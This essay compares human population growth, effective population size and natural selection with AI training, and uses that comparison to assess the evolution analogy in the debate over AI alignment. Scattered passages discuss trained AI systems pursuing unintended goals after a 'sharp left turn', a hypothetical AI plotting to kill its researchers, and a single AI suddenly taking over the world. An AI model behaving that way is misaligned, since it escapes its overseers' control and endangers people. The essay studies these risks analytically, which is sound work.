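Diversity can also keep falling after numbers recover. Fontsere and colleagues call this delayed loss a drift debt, which occurs when effective size has dropped but diversity has not yet fallen to the level that the smaller size can maintain. Human diversity, by contrast, is slowly rising because it is far below what the present population could eventually maintain.

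Humans also have far more new mutations than cranes. At the mutation rate that Fontsere and colleagues used, a generation of 840 cranes has a new mutation at only about one in 41,000 DNA positions. Living humans have about 200 new mutations at every position, so a particular mutation does not take long to occur.

Drift has probably left all humans carrying some very mildly harmful alleles, but these did not prevent later population growth. The crane example shows that a larger head count does not prove a species is genetically healthy, but it gives no reason to think that human growth is about to reverse.

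### Why recent growth must leave a gap

The argument for treating the gap between census and effective size as irrelevant is that any species that grew from a small population to eight billion within the last 400 generations would have a low long-term effective size, however well it was doing.

If two species each had eight billion members, but one had reached that number 400 generations ago and the other had held it for many billions of generations, their effective sizes would differ enormously. The first species would have a much lower effective size because its genomes would still reflect a smaller past population, but it would be just as numerous as the second. Its low effective size would indicate that its growth was recent, which does not make that growth any smaller.

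This reply works if success means present numbers, but less well for measures that account for time. McShea points out that a trend over human history need not hold over the timescale of human evolution. Desmond and Ramsey report that two contributors to their volume, Kathryn Demps and Peter Richerson, are cautious about calling *Homo sapiens* a success already, because its explosive growth has taken so little time in evolutionary terms.

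### Large brains came long before large numbers

The gap does support the claim that human ancestors had large brains and tools long before they became abundant. *Homo erectus* evolved more than two million years ago and spread from Africa across Eurasia. Yet genetic estimates of our ancestors' effective population size remain in the tens of thousands for most of the last million years, and the estimate from Alu insertions for an earlier period is no larger.

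The head count may have been much higher, but even the archaeological estimate of one million people is tiny compared with today's population. *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 300,000 years when farming began, and PRB puts the world population at that time at only five million. The species therefore became abundant in roughly the last 3% of its history.

PRB attributes population growth since 1800 largely to advances in public health, medicine and nutrition, which lowered death rates. That period was too short for natural selection to substantially change the brain. If large brains and tools were enough to produce eight billion people, we would expect them to have done so much earlier. This weakens any argument that infers the quality of evolved human minds directly from the size of the population.

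The best reply is that knowledge takes time to accumulate. Demps and Richerson argue that cultural change accelerated about 50,000 years ago, when populations had become large enough, and again after the last ice age. More people produced more innovations, which let them exploit more resources and supported further growth. On this account, evolved minds made the later growth possible, though their effect on population size was delayed. This history seems plausible to me, but it means that population size resulted from minds, accumulated knowledge and favourable conditions together.

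Other species with large brains did not become abundant. Neanderthals and Denisovans also made tools, and both are extinct. McShea warns that as the number of groups in a system increases, the most extreme group is likely to become more extreme even if nothing pushes all of them in that direction. Judging the evolutionary success of large brains by *Homo sapiens* alone has a similar problem, because it considers only the species that did best.

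Our ancestors succeeded at surviving long before their population grew. They persisted for more than a million years without being numerous, and their effective size was similar to that of chimpanzees and gorillas.

### How large is the human lead in births?

Cumulative births give a more balanced comparison between a species that became numerous recently and one whose population stayed modest for a long time. PRB estimates that about 117 billion members of our species have ever been born.

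Compare this with an imaginary species of great ape that has 500,000 members, has births equal to 5% of its population each year, and lasts for a million years:

500,000 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 25 billion births

The eight billion people alive today outnumber this ape species by 16,000 to one, but only about five times as many humans as apes of this species have ever been born. The ape's population, birth rate and duration are all assumptions, so the table shows the effect of changing each one separately, along with two changes to the human figure.

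| Assumption changed | Ape births | Human births | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 billion | 117 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Ape population of 250,000 | 12.5 billion | 117 billion | 9.4-fold |
| Ape population of 2 million | 100 billion | 117 billion | 1.2-fold |
| Ape births of 8% a year | 40 billion | 117 billion | 2.9-fold |
| Apes counted only since 190,000 BCE | 4.8 billion | 117 billion | 24-fold |
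| Half as many human births before 1 CE | 25 billion | 89 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Human ancestors included for the full million years | 25 billion | 125 billion | 5.0-fold |

The last row assumes 200,000 ancestors and births of 5% a year before 190,000 BCE. An ape population of 250,000 may be more realistic than 500,000, because the average ratio of effective to census size is 0.1 and the ape's effective size is 21,000 to 25,000. That would make the human lead closer to ninefold. The choice of period matters more than the ape population estimate. Humans are far ahead over the same 192,000 years, but limiting the comparison to that period removes most of the ape's advantage in persistence.

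PRB's figure is also uncertain. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE and assumes a constant rate of growth between each pair of dates. For most of prehistory, it assumes 80 births per 1,000 people each year, because life expectancy may have been only about ten years. The two earliest entries in PRB's table do not match this method. Recalculating them gives 1.6 billion births before 50,000 BCE instead of 7.9 billion, and 11 billion between then and 8000 BCE instead of 1.1 billion. These errors partly cancel, so the total rises only to about 121 billion.

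Births are an odd measure of success, because a population in which most children die needs more births to maintain its size and so scores higher. Counting years lived avoids this problem. PRB's population figures imply about two trillion years of human life, four times the 500 billion for the ape species.

By either measure, the human lead is recent. PRB's table puts only about nine billion births before 8000 BCE, or 13 billion after the recalculation, so the ape species would have been ahead at that time. But the lead is now growing quickly. At 17 births per 1,000 people, about 135 million people are born each year. At that rate, humans would need only about 185 years to equal the ape's births over a million years.

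### Growth does not favour one allele over another

If evolutionary success means that some alleles spread at the expense of others, population growth counts as success only if carriers of some alleles benefit more than carriers of others.

Suppose 30% of the gene copies at one position are allele A and 70% are allele B. Five million people carry three million copies of A and seven million of B. If the population grows to eight billion and all carriers benefit equally, they carry 4.8 billion copies of A and 11.2 billion of B. Both counts have increased 1,600-fold, but A still makes up 30% of the copies. As Buskell notes, reproductive success is relative to the other members of the population.

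We could count copies instead, but by that measure harmful alleles have succeeded too. If new mutations keep a harmful allele at a constant low frequency, its copies increase by the same factor as those of A and B, even though selection acts against it.

Population growth can still spread a species' genes at the expense of other species. The alleles that all living humans share have billions of copies, while much of the Neanderthals' DNA disappeared with them. This is an evolutionary gain for the human lineage, but it began when *Homo sapiens* replaced its relatives, tens of thousands of years before the human population reached a billion.

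## Does the gap weaken the claim that evolution succeeded in aligning humans?

The gap weakens the claim somewhat, mainly because it shows how recently humans became numerous, but a population of eight billion is still not a failure. The gap also has little bearing on whether trained AI systems will want what their designers intended, because we can observe what people want without measuring population size.

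### What Soares and Yudkowsky infer from evolution

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They start from a mismatch between what natural selection favoured and what people want. Selection favoured genes that spread, but left people with proxies such as the enjoyment of food and sex. Early humans could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans can, but they still do not eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

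Soares expects something similar in AI. A system may behave well in training because its drives happen to produce good behaviour there. If its abilities then suddenly extend to many new situations, a change he calls the sharp left turn, it may follow those drives in ways its designers never wanted.

The psychological half of this argument is fairly secure. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* describes taste buds as an adaptation to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, though people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate. Evolutionary psychologists had reached a similar view by the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that brains have separate adaptations for dealing with food, mates, offspring and so on, and rejected the idea that brains calculate fitness.

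Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans do not optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He hopes the first is uncontroversial and accepts that the second is more open to argument. Applied to AI, the first becomes the claim that trained systems may have goals other than those their training rewarded, and the second becomes the claim that the result will be disastrous.

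Soares uses thought experiments to argue that humans don't care only about genetic fitness. In one, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that helps you survive just as well by calculation. In another, you can die now and have your atoms rearranged into a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept both offers, but hardly anyone would.

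In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that many people do want children. They argue that people care about children and families, and hardly at all about genes. They point out that people compete for promotions and places at elite universities far more than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors, and that most tyrants in history did not even try to have thousands of children. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and extends healthy life without changing the person's personality. They expect that many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it.

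They do not think that a little care for humans would be enough to make AI safe either. They expect that an AI that cared about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness would eventually invent things that are to friendliness what birth control is to reproduction. These inventions might satisfy the AI's version of friendliness but would be worthless to us.

### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, considers the same history a success. He treats natural selection as an optimiser whose score is something like the number of copies of the genes that make humans human. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he says, humans score more than four orders of magnitude higher. Census figures support this, since eight billion people outnumber a species of 500,000 apes by 16,000 to one.

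In this comparison, the equivalent of an AI catastrophe is a score of zero. Humans would have scored zero if they had become so intelligent that they stopped reproducing and died out. Instead, a huge rise in the score accompanied the human brain. Cannell concludes that evolution solved alignment "in the only sense that actually matters".

Cannell therefore regards contraception as a detail. He thinks Soares criticizes one component of the design and misses how well the whole design performed. Making people consciously calculate their genetic fitness would probably have worked badly, because a brain runs on only about 20 watts and needs simpler guides to action. Evolution instead produced many overlapping drives, some of which can fail in most individuals without harming the species. Cannell also points out that contraception is at least 5,000 years old and that some people do pursue descendants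 deliberately, such as noble families preoccupied with their bloodlines and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm. If the other drives failed too often, the genes of such people would become more common.

Cannell puts the argument more formally in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre. People have reshaped the world according to their own aims for about 10,000 years, and the resulting world scores very highly on genetic fitness. Any mismatch between human aims and fitness must therefore have had a small net effect.

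This does not quite follow. A high score shows that pursuing human aims did not ruin genetic fitness, but it does not show how much higher the score would have been if people had pursued fitness directly. Cannell counts evolution as successful as long as the score did not fall to near zero. He compares it to someone with $100 billion, who has not failed at being rich just because the maximum possible fortune might be $100 trillion. His argument is therefore about whether evolution failed catastrophically. In the dialogue he calls it "true but uninteresting" that individual humans do not mentally optimise for genetic fitness.

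The main objection is that natural selection favours alleles that increase their share of the population's gene copies, whatever happens to the total number. In a comment under Cannell's post, TekhneMakre imagines an allele A that helps its carriers reproduce slightly more than others but makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less, and an allele B that does the reverse. A spreads to the whole species, even if the species then goes extinct, while B disappears. Cannell replies that a gene that rose to 100% while cutting the population from a million to ten would score perfectly on a measure based only on share. He adds that the exact measure does not matter, because humans are a success by any reasonable one.

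TekhneMakre eventually stopped calling humans "misaligned" with evolution, since evolution has no aims for the long-term future. But he kept the substance of the argument under the name "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve another. Head counts are irrelevant to this version because it claims only that the goals differ, without reference to a score.

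*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a more recent forum post, also cites the population explosion but reaches a milder conclusion. It describes humans as "somewhat" aligned with spreading their genes, because most people want there to be many future people who resemble them. It also rejects the thought experiment about replacing DNA, arguing that selection acts on heritable traits, whatever molecule encodes them. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why cells don't carry extra copies of the genome, which would be very little burden for most animals.

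The post then suggests that the drives that seem misaligned led people to build an industrial civilisation, and that a species more devoted to having babies might have ended up with fewer members. One commenter objected that nobody could define or measure that alternative history, whereas we can measure how many children people have now, which is far above chance and far below the maximum. The reply conceded that the argument about industrial civilisation was the most speculative in the post.

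*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the weak claim that a selection process can produce something whose goals differ from what the process selected for, but argues that stronger conclusions need direct evidence from AI systems. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects evolution as a guide to AI training.

### What if we use effective size in Cannell's measure?

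We might use effective population size, which none of these writers mentions, to test the claim that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. The table keeps Cannell's method of giving a great ape species a score of 1 and changes only what we count.

| What we count | Humans | Great ape species | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals alive today | 8 billion | 500,000 | 16,000 |
| Long-term effective size, against chimpanzees | 10,000 to 20,000 | 21,000 | 0.5 to 0.95 |
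| Long-term effective size, against gorillas | 10,000 to 20,000 | 25,000 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Recent effective size | about 5 billion | at most 1 million | at least 5,000 |

Humans no longer lead apes when the comparison uses long-term effective population size. The exact mutation rate hardly matters here, because an error in it would affect the human and ape estimates in roughly the same way.

This is not a fair refutation of Cannell, because he is counting gene copies and long-term effective size does not. There are about 16 billion copies of a typical human gene, however similar those copies are. Genetic diversity has risen by only about 1% since farming began, while the population has grown at least a thousandfold. If farming had never been invented and there were still five million people, the human score in the middle rows would be almost the same as it is with eight billion, so that score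 cannot be used to judge whether the growth was a success.

Long-term effective size would also be a misleading measure of success. A species that split into isolated groups could gain effective size without gaining any members. Ordinary natural selection could also lower effective size, because a beneficial allele that spreads through the whole species reduces the genetic diversity around it.

The last row of the table uses recent effective size, which is closer to what Cannell means. The human figure applies the ratio from the Inuit genealogies to the whole world. The ape figure is an upper limit, because 500,000 apes would have an effective size of only about a million even if they all had the same number of offspring. Humans still lead by a factor of at least 5,000. DNA-based estimates of recent human effective size are much lower, but none covers the whole world.

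Some other measures shrink the lead without removing it. Counting everyone ever born, for example, cuts it from 16,000-fold to around fivefold. This weakens the part of Cannell's argument that relies on an exceptionally high score, but not the part that requires only a score above zero, because humans are not extinct and so score above zero on any sensible measure.

The choice of measure could matter more in future. A commenter on Cannell's post observed that human history so far fits equally well with a process that rewards copies of DNA molecules, one that also rewards copies in accurate simulations, and one that rewards anything that works like DNA. If people ever replaced their DNA or moved into computers, they would score enormously high on some of these measures and zero on others.

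### Growth as a test in new conditions

Effective size is more useful for working out when the high score appeared. The next table applies Cannell's measure to past populations, using the Population Reference Bureau's estimates and two possible sizes for the ape species.

| Date | People alive | Score against 500,000 apes | Score against 250,000 apes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 BCE | 2 million | 4 | 8 |
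| 8000 BCE | 5 million | 10 | 20 |
| 1 CE | 300 million | 600 | 1,200 |
| 1650 | 500 million | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1900 | 1.7 billion | 3,400 | 6,800 |
| 1950 | 2.5 billion | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 2022 | 8.0 billion | 16,000 | 32,000 |

Humans have therefore scored above 10,000 for only one to three generations. Apes were probably more numerous in the past, which would make the early scores even lower. The first two rows are very rough, but the low long-term effective size is also evidence that humans were not especially common for most of their history.

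Natural selection had therefore shaped hunger, sexual desire and parental love long before these drives produced a large population. It cannot have favoured them because they would later lead to factories and vaccines. This counts against the suggestion in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* that the population explosion helps explain why humans don't have a stronger drive to reproduce. The explosion came too late to explain this, even if the same drives happened to make it possible. Trade-offs in the lives of foragers might be the reason, since parents with too many children may have raised fewer of them to adulthood.

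Selection has also had little time to correct these drives. Alleles that were already common could have changed substantially in frequency since farming began, but not since 1750, when there were fewer than one billion people. Most of the growth in absolute numbers came after that, so it is evidence of how old drives work in new conditions. This makes it more relevant to AI, where the worry is also about how learned aims will work outside training.

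Optimists can point out that the drives performed very well. Cannell notes that human fitness has risen greatly, rather than collapsing, since the conditions in which humans evolved ended about 10,000 years ago. People went from small bands to cities and empires, and in each setting they had enough surviving children to keep the population growing. Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* likewise argues that evolution suggests "robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties".

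Pessimists can ask which human desires the population growth tested. According to the historian Bret Devereaux's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), rapid growth begins when deaths decline while birth rates stay mostly constant. It has happened only once in each society that has gone through it. People wanted to stay alive and keep their children alive, and new technology made this much easier. Sex still usually led to births, so the population grew. That growth is weaker evidence about what happens once people can also choose how many children to have.

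The United States shows how quickly human population growth can change. In the late 18th century, Thomas Malthus used the country as an example of growth without shortages and estimated that its population would double every 25 years. A comment under *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, a forum post about human progress, applies this rate to the 2.5 million people living there in 1776. Five doublings give 80 million in 1901, close to the 76.2 million counted in the 1900 census. Five more would give about 2.6 billion today, more than seven times the actual population. The commenter attributes the slowdown to reliable contraception, but another reader pointed out that growth fell behind Malthus's rate before reliable contraception existed. Immigration also contributed to the early growth. Whatever caused the slowdown, it happened too fast to be genetic, so largely the same drives produced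 very different growth under different conditions.

TekhneMakre draws a more general conclusion. People develop technology for their own reasons, and the power it gives them also produces more copies of their DNA for a while. We should not count this as evidence that they want more copies. To find out what people want, we have to look at what they do when they no longer need to pursue other things first.

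Cannell objects that by saying "for a while", TekhneMakre assumes the decline that needs to be proved. He argues that we should learn from what has happened, not from our predictions. This is a good reply to the argument that humans will fail evolution's test because AI will kill them, since that argument uses the catastrophe claim to support itself. It works less well against evidence about what people want now. A commenter on his post noted that if researchers looked inside an AI and found it plotting to kill them, they would have strong evidence of danger while they were still alive. Cannell agreed that observed mental states count as evidence. By the same standard, falling birth rates and people saying they would happily give up their DNA also count.

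How far birth rates will fall is uncertain. Several commenters expect natural selection to reverse the decline, because people who want many children will leave more descendants. This is plausible over a long enough period, but an allele with a 5% advantage would take about 1,200 years to rise from 10% to 50% frequency, and technology may change what people can choose long before then. Selection on many alleles at once could act faster, and so could the spread of cultures that encourage large families.

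We might also expect growth before a disaster. *The Darwinian Honeymoon* gives the example of chickens. Their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, numbered perhaps in the tens of millions, while there may have been a billion domestic chickens by 1700. (These figures came from a language model, so they are very rough.) Most had food, shelter and room to roam. Then antibiotics, vaccines and vitamin D supplements let farmers keep huge numbers of birds indoors, and the birds' lives became much worse. Their past growth in numbers would have been a very poor guide to their future.

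*Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon* infers that human progress should count for less as evidence about the future. If growth is likely whether the eventual outcome is good or bad, it is weak evidence about which to expect. The original post acknowledges that humans have far more control over their circumstances than chickens ever did. But the chicken example exposes a problem with Cannell's measure. Chicken numbers kept rising after factory farming began, so by a count of gene copies, factory farming was a further success for chickens.

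The recency of population growth thus bears mainly on the catastrophe claim. A confident prediction of disaster assumes that old drives always collapse in new conditions. The recent growth is some evidence that they don't, but it is poor evidence about conditions much further from those of the past. The different-goals claim is unaffected, because people would still use contraception and value things other than their genes if there were eight million of them instead of eight billion.

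### Eight billion people are not eight billion trials

The size of the human population can make Cannell's evidence look stronger than it is. All living people inherited their basic drives from the same ancestral population, so they count as one result when we estimate how often evolution produces intelligent minds that go on reproducing.

Suppose we know nothing about the chance of success, so we treat every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one success, our estimate for the next attempt should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. After eight billion independent successes, it should be almost exactly 1. One success is easy to get by luck, since a process that fails 95% of the time still succeeds once in 20 attempts on average.

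Statisticians have a way of treating cases between these extremes. If n observations all have a correlation of r with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent observations. With a correlation of only 0.1, eight billion people are worth 10. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. The right value depends on the question, and nobody has measured it for this one, but adding another billion people would make almost no difference.

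Low genetic diversity illustrates this, but the argument doesn't need it. *Drosophila simulans* has about ten times as much diversity as humans, yet its members also share a body plan and a set of instincts. A human species with that much diversity would still be a single case of an ape evolving the ability to build a technological civilisation. The argument depends on the common origin of the drives, which we would know about even if effective size were much larger.

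Optimists might answer that one design can still undergo many tests. People with similar innate drives have lived in thousands of societies, from Arctic hunting camps to modern cities, and nearly all of these societies raised enough children to continue for many generations. This is good evidence that the drives are robust, but much weaker evidence of how likely evolution was to produce them. The equivalent question for AI is how likely a training process is to produce a system with robust aims.

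Cannell also argues that a large population is an advantage because individual differences average out, so the group can serve an aim that almost none of its members pursue. He expects the same to happen if there are many AI systems with roughly equal power.

But averaging removes only the differences that individuals do not share. Suppose each person's aims differ from genetic fitness by a shared amount plus a personal amount. If the shared part has variance S and the personal part has variance P, the average over n people has variance

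S + P/n

With eight billion people, P/n is practically zero, but S is unchanged. A taste for sugar or for sex without pregnancy does not average out if nearly everyone has it. Copies of one AI model are even more alike than people are because they run on the same learned parameters, so a million copies could share a flaw that a million independently designed systems would not.

Cannell accepts that his analogy would fail if a single AI suddenly took over the world. He compares this to one medieval person gaining magical powers and remaking the world to suit themselves. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness, and he calls the remaining 10% to 50% a high risk, though he considers a sudden takeover unlikely.

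The single-lineage argument weakens confidence on both sides of the dispute about catastrophe, because a single case, whether read as a good outcome or as mismatched goals, cannot show how training will usually turn out. A commenter on Cannell's post who tried to separate the claims put the chance of catastrophic failure at perhaps 50% for the kind of AI he expected, if nobody made special efforts to align it. He did not base this on human evolution, which he thought too unlike AI training to help. The argument does less to weaken the different-goals claim, because that claim is only that a mismatch can happen, and one example is enough to show it.

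### Only survivors can ask the question

If our ancestors' drives had led to extinction, no humans would exist to debate whether those drives had failed. Cannell concedes that we wouldn't be here if such failures had been too common.

Perhaps 90% of intelligent species stop reproducing and die out, or perhaps only 10% do. In either case, members of a species that still exists will find that it has survived. On this reasoning, our own survival does not help us decide between the two possibilities, however large our population is.

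One could respond that the second possibility produces nine times as many surviving species. If we should expect to find ourselves where there are more observers, our existence favours it by nine to one. Cannell similarly suggests in a footnote that successful civilisations might run many simulations of their own history, in which case most people who experience a history like ours would be in the real or simulated past of a successful civilisation. Both responses depend on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers have not settled, and Cannell's also depends on guesses about what future civilisations will do.

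His more practical answer is that if intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we might have found traces of them, such as the ruins of dinosaur cities or other lost civilisations. We have found none, and survivorship bias does not explain their absence, since an earlier species could have died out without preventing our existence.

But the lack of ruins could also mean that no other species on Earth ever became intelligent enough to build cities. A commenter on the post raised this possibility and thought it was part of the answer. It would also explain why we have found no other successful technological species, which Cannell does not discuss. If several species had reached this stage and usually thrived, we would expect to see some of them or their remains. Finding neither successes nor failures suggests that very few species reached this stage, in which case the missing ruins are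 weak evidence of how often such species fail. Traces from tens of millions of years ago might also be hard to recognise.

Survivorship explains why the human score is not zero, but a species could survive with only five million members. Explaining why we see a score of 16,000 requires a further selection effect. Around nine-tenths of all people were born after farming began, so a typical person lives in a large population. That would be true even if most species like ours stayed small or declined soon after growing.

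A low effective size does not establish that our ancestors came close to extinction, so it is not enough to show that they survived by luck. The proposed bottleneck 900,000 years ago is in serious doubt. Even if it were real, it would not show that human drives had failed, because a change in climate could also have caused it.

Survivorship weakens human history as evidence against the catastrophe claim, but it doesn't make that history evidence for catastrophe. It doesn't affect the different-goals claim, because living people can report what they want and compare it with what would spread their genes.

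## Was selection on humans a weaker optimiser than AI training is?

Selection on our ancestors was less precise than AI training. It had little effect on fitness differences smaller than about one in 20,000, while AI training can accumulate very weak signals across billions of parameters. But this imprecision is far too small to explain why people do not directly aim to spread their genes. More precise training also does not guarantee that a system will behave as intended in new conditions.

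### Why effective size limits selection

Most new alleles disappear within a few generations, even if they help their carriers. The chance that a new allele instead spreads to the whole population is its fixation probability. Geneticists usually calculate it with a formula that Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura derived. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, give the version for organisms with one genome copy. For people, who have two, the formula is

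φ = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s/N)) / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s))

Here φ is the fixation probability and s is the advantage that each copy of the allele gives. As s approaches zero, φ approaches 1/(2N), because without selection each of the 2N copies of the gene is equally likely to take over.

The table sets both N and Ne to 10,000, so a neutral allele has a 0.005% chance of fixation.

| Advantage or harm per copy | Chance of fixation if helpful | Compared with a neutral allele | Compared with a neutral allele if harmful |
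|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.006% | 1.2 times | 0.8 times |
| 0.00005 | 0.012% | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 4 times | 0.07 times |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 40 times | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 2% | 400 times | practically zero |

Selection starts to matter more than drift when s is around 1/(2Ne), or 0.00005 in this example. If parents have two surviving children on average, that is one extra surviving child for every 10,000 carriers. The boundary is gradual, and *Molecular Population Genetics* puts it at 1/Ne instead. Either way, the same mutation can be effectively neutral in a species with a small Ne and subject to selection in one with a large Ne.

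The threshold exists because drift limits how long selection can act. If an allele with an advantage of 0.001 starts at 50% in the population of 10,000, selection matches the typical effect of drift after about 200 generations, when each has moved the frequency by about five percentage points. With an advantage of 0.00001, this would take about two million generations, but drift alone would eliminate the allele or bring it to 100% in about 28,000 generations on average.

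Census size does not change this threshold. For a given Ne, a larger census size lowers the chance that a particular beneficial mutation spreads, which is about 2s × Ne/N when selection is strong, but it also produces proportionally more mutations. The two effects cancel, so the rate at which beneficial alleles take over depends on Ne and not on N.

The formula assumes a constant population size, so we cannot simply insert eight billion for N and 20,000 for Ne. Recent growth has lowered the threshold, since an effective size of five billion would put it at one in 10 billion. But far too few generations have passed since that growth for selection to make such small refinements to human drives.

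Joshi and colleagues studied alleles that change the population size. Suppose an allele gives its carriers a small advantage and also lets the whole population grow, for example by making more food available to everyone. As the allele spreads, the population grows and drift weakens, which can make fixation much more likely than the standard formula predicts. Growth that benefits everyone equally can therefore help an allele spread, provided the allele also has some advantage of its own. This effect probably matters little for the recent human expansion, which was too fast for the spread of a new allele to have caused it.

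### The drift barrier

The geneticist Michael Lynch used the same threshold to explain why traits stop improving. As a trait gets closer to perfect, further improvements usually bring smaller benefits. Once the benefits fall below about 1/(2Ne), drift prevents selection from reliably favouring those improvements. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier.

His main example is the mutation rate. Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection should favour more accurate copying of DNA. But an allele that adds only a few mutations per generation may do too little harm for selection to remove it from a small population. Species with a large Ne should therefore have lower mutation rates. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* reports that the rate is roughly inversely proportional to Ne across species whose effective sizes differ by up to a thousandfold.

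The same paper notes that enzymes outside central metabolism are on average about 30 times less efficient than those within it. This would make sense if improving them had less effect on fitness, though some of them may not need to work faster.

The drift barrier is less useful for comparing closely related species. According to *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, it is unclear whether the drift barrier explains differences in mutation rate among mammals, whose effective sizes vary much less. Humans and chimpanzees have similar long-term effective sizes and therefore similar thresholds, so a difference in the precision of selection is unlikely to explain why their minds differ.

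### Were human drives above the threshold?

Drives such as hunger, fear, sexual desire and parental love can greatly affect survival and fertility. Suppose an allele makes hungry people search a little longer for food, so that carriers raise 2.02 children on average instead of two. This is a 1% advantage, 200 times the threshold.

Any single copy of such an allele would still have a 98% chance of disappearing. But many different mutations could probably make hunger slightly stronger. If 1,000 single-letter changes had this effect, one would arise and survive about every 600 generations, or 16,000 years, in a population of 10,000. This could have happened dozens of times in the last million years.

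If a heritable desire to spread one's genes had raised the number of surviving children by 1%, selection could also have favoured it despite drift. Drift alone therefore cannot explain why people rely on proxies instead.

A better explanation is that selection had no suitable variation to work with. Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. Selection cannot favour a trait that does not vary. A larger effective population size would have helped only if the extra mutations had produced people who understood the concept and cared about it.

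However, people could have wanted many descendants without knowing anything about genes. In a comment on Pope's essay, Oliver Sourbut noted that people seem to care a lot about lineage, legacy and children, and suggested social norms as one possible reason. Our ancestors may have varied in how much they wanted descendants, even if they did not vary in their understanding of genetic fitness. But a conscious desire for descendants might have added little when sex and parental love already led to children.

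Drift could still explain small flaws in human drives. If a slightly weaker taste for sugar would have increased the number of surviving children by only one in 100,000, selection would hardly have favoured it. But the enjoyment of sex without pregnancy is a larger flaw. Before reliable contraception, a drive for sex and a drive for offspring would often have led to the same behaviour.

### When many genes affect one trait

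Most human drives depend on many genes, so an allele can have a tiny effect on fitness even if the drive matters a lot. Selection may still be able to adjust the drive, because each allele's effect on fitness depends on how far the population is from the optimum.

Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, modelled a trait whose value is the number of "plus" alleles in a genome. Fitness is highest at some optimum and falls on either side according to

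W(z) = e^(−s(z − θ)²)

where z is the trait value, θ is the optimum and s now measures how sharply fitness falls.

Suppose 1,000 positions affect the trait, the optimum is 500 plus alleles, and s is one in a million. At the optimum, a single change lowers fitness by one in a million, which is one-fiftieth of the threshold for a population of 10,000. But if the average is 50 alleles too low, one more plus allele raises fitness by about one in 10,000, or twice the threshold. Selection therefore becomes more effective as the trait gets further from its optimum.

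If mutations in both directions are equally common, the model predicts that the population average will usually stay within about three alleles of the optimum. Without selection, it would typically be about 13 alleles away. Drift can therefore randomly change which alleles people carry while the trait stays close to its optimum.

Mutation can also push the average away from the optimum. If mutations weaken a drive more often than they strengthen it, the average may settle below the optimum, especially when Ne is low. Lynch and Menor found that selection on many linked positions can make this worse by lowering Ne. Their main model has no recombination and uses no human data, so we can't use it to estimate how far mutation pushes human drives from their optima.

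### How gradient descent works

An AI language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and calculates a loss, which is lower when the outputs are better. It also calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a little in the direction that should reduce the loss:

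new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls the size of the step. The calculation is repeated many times.

Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would be slow, so developers usually estimate it from a random sample called a minibatch. The estimate is noisy because a different sample would have given a slightly different gradient. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, just as drift in one generation is inversely proportional to the square root of population size.

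Suppose the true gradient for one parameter is 0.1, but the gradients of individual examples have a standard deviation of 10. With 100 examples per batch, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so a step goes in the wrong direction about 46% of the time. But if the true gradient stays the same for 10,000 steps, the signal adds up to 1,000 and the noise typically to about 100, so the parameter will almost certainly have moved in the right direction.

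The comparison between the drift threshold in population genetics and AI training is an inference from both fields. The main difference is that an allele can be lost, and selection cannot favour it again until mutation or migration reintroduces it, whereas a parameter that moves the wrong way can move back on the next step. Weak training signals can therefore accumulate for as long as training lasts, and developers can lower the learning rate to reduce the remaining fluctuations.

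Gradient descent also uses much more information per step than natural selection does. It estimates the effect of every parameter separately, whereas natural selection acts on the survival and reproduction of whole organisms. It does not depend on a useful mutation appearing first.

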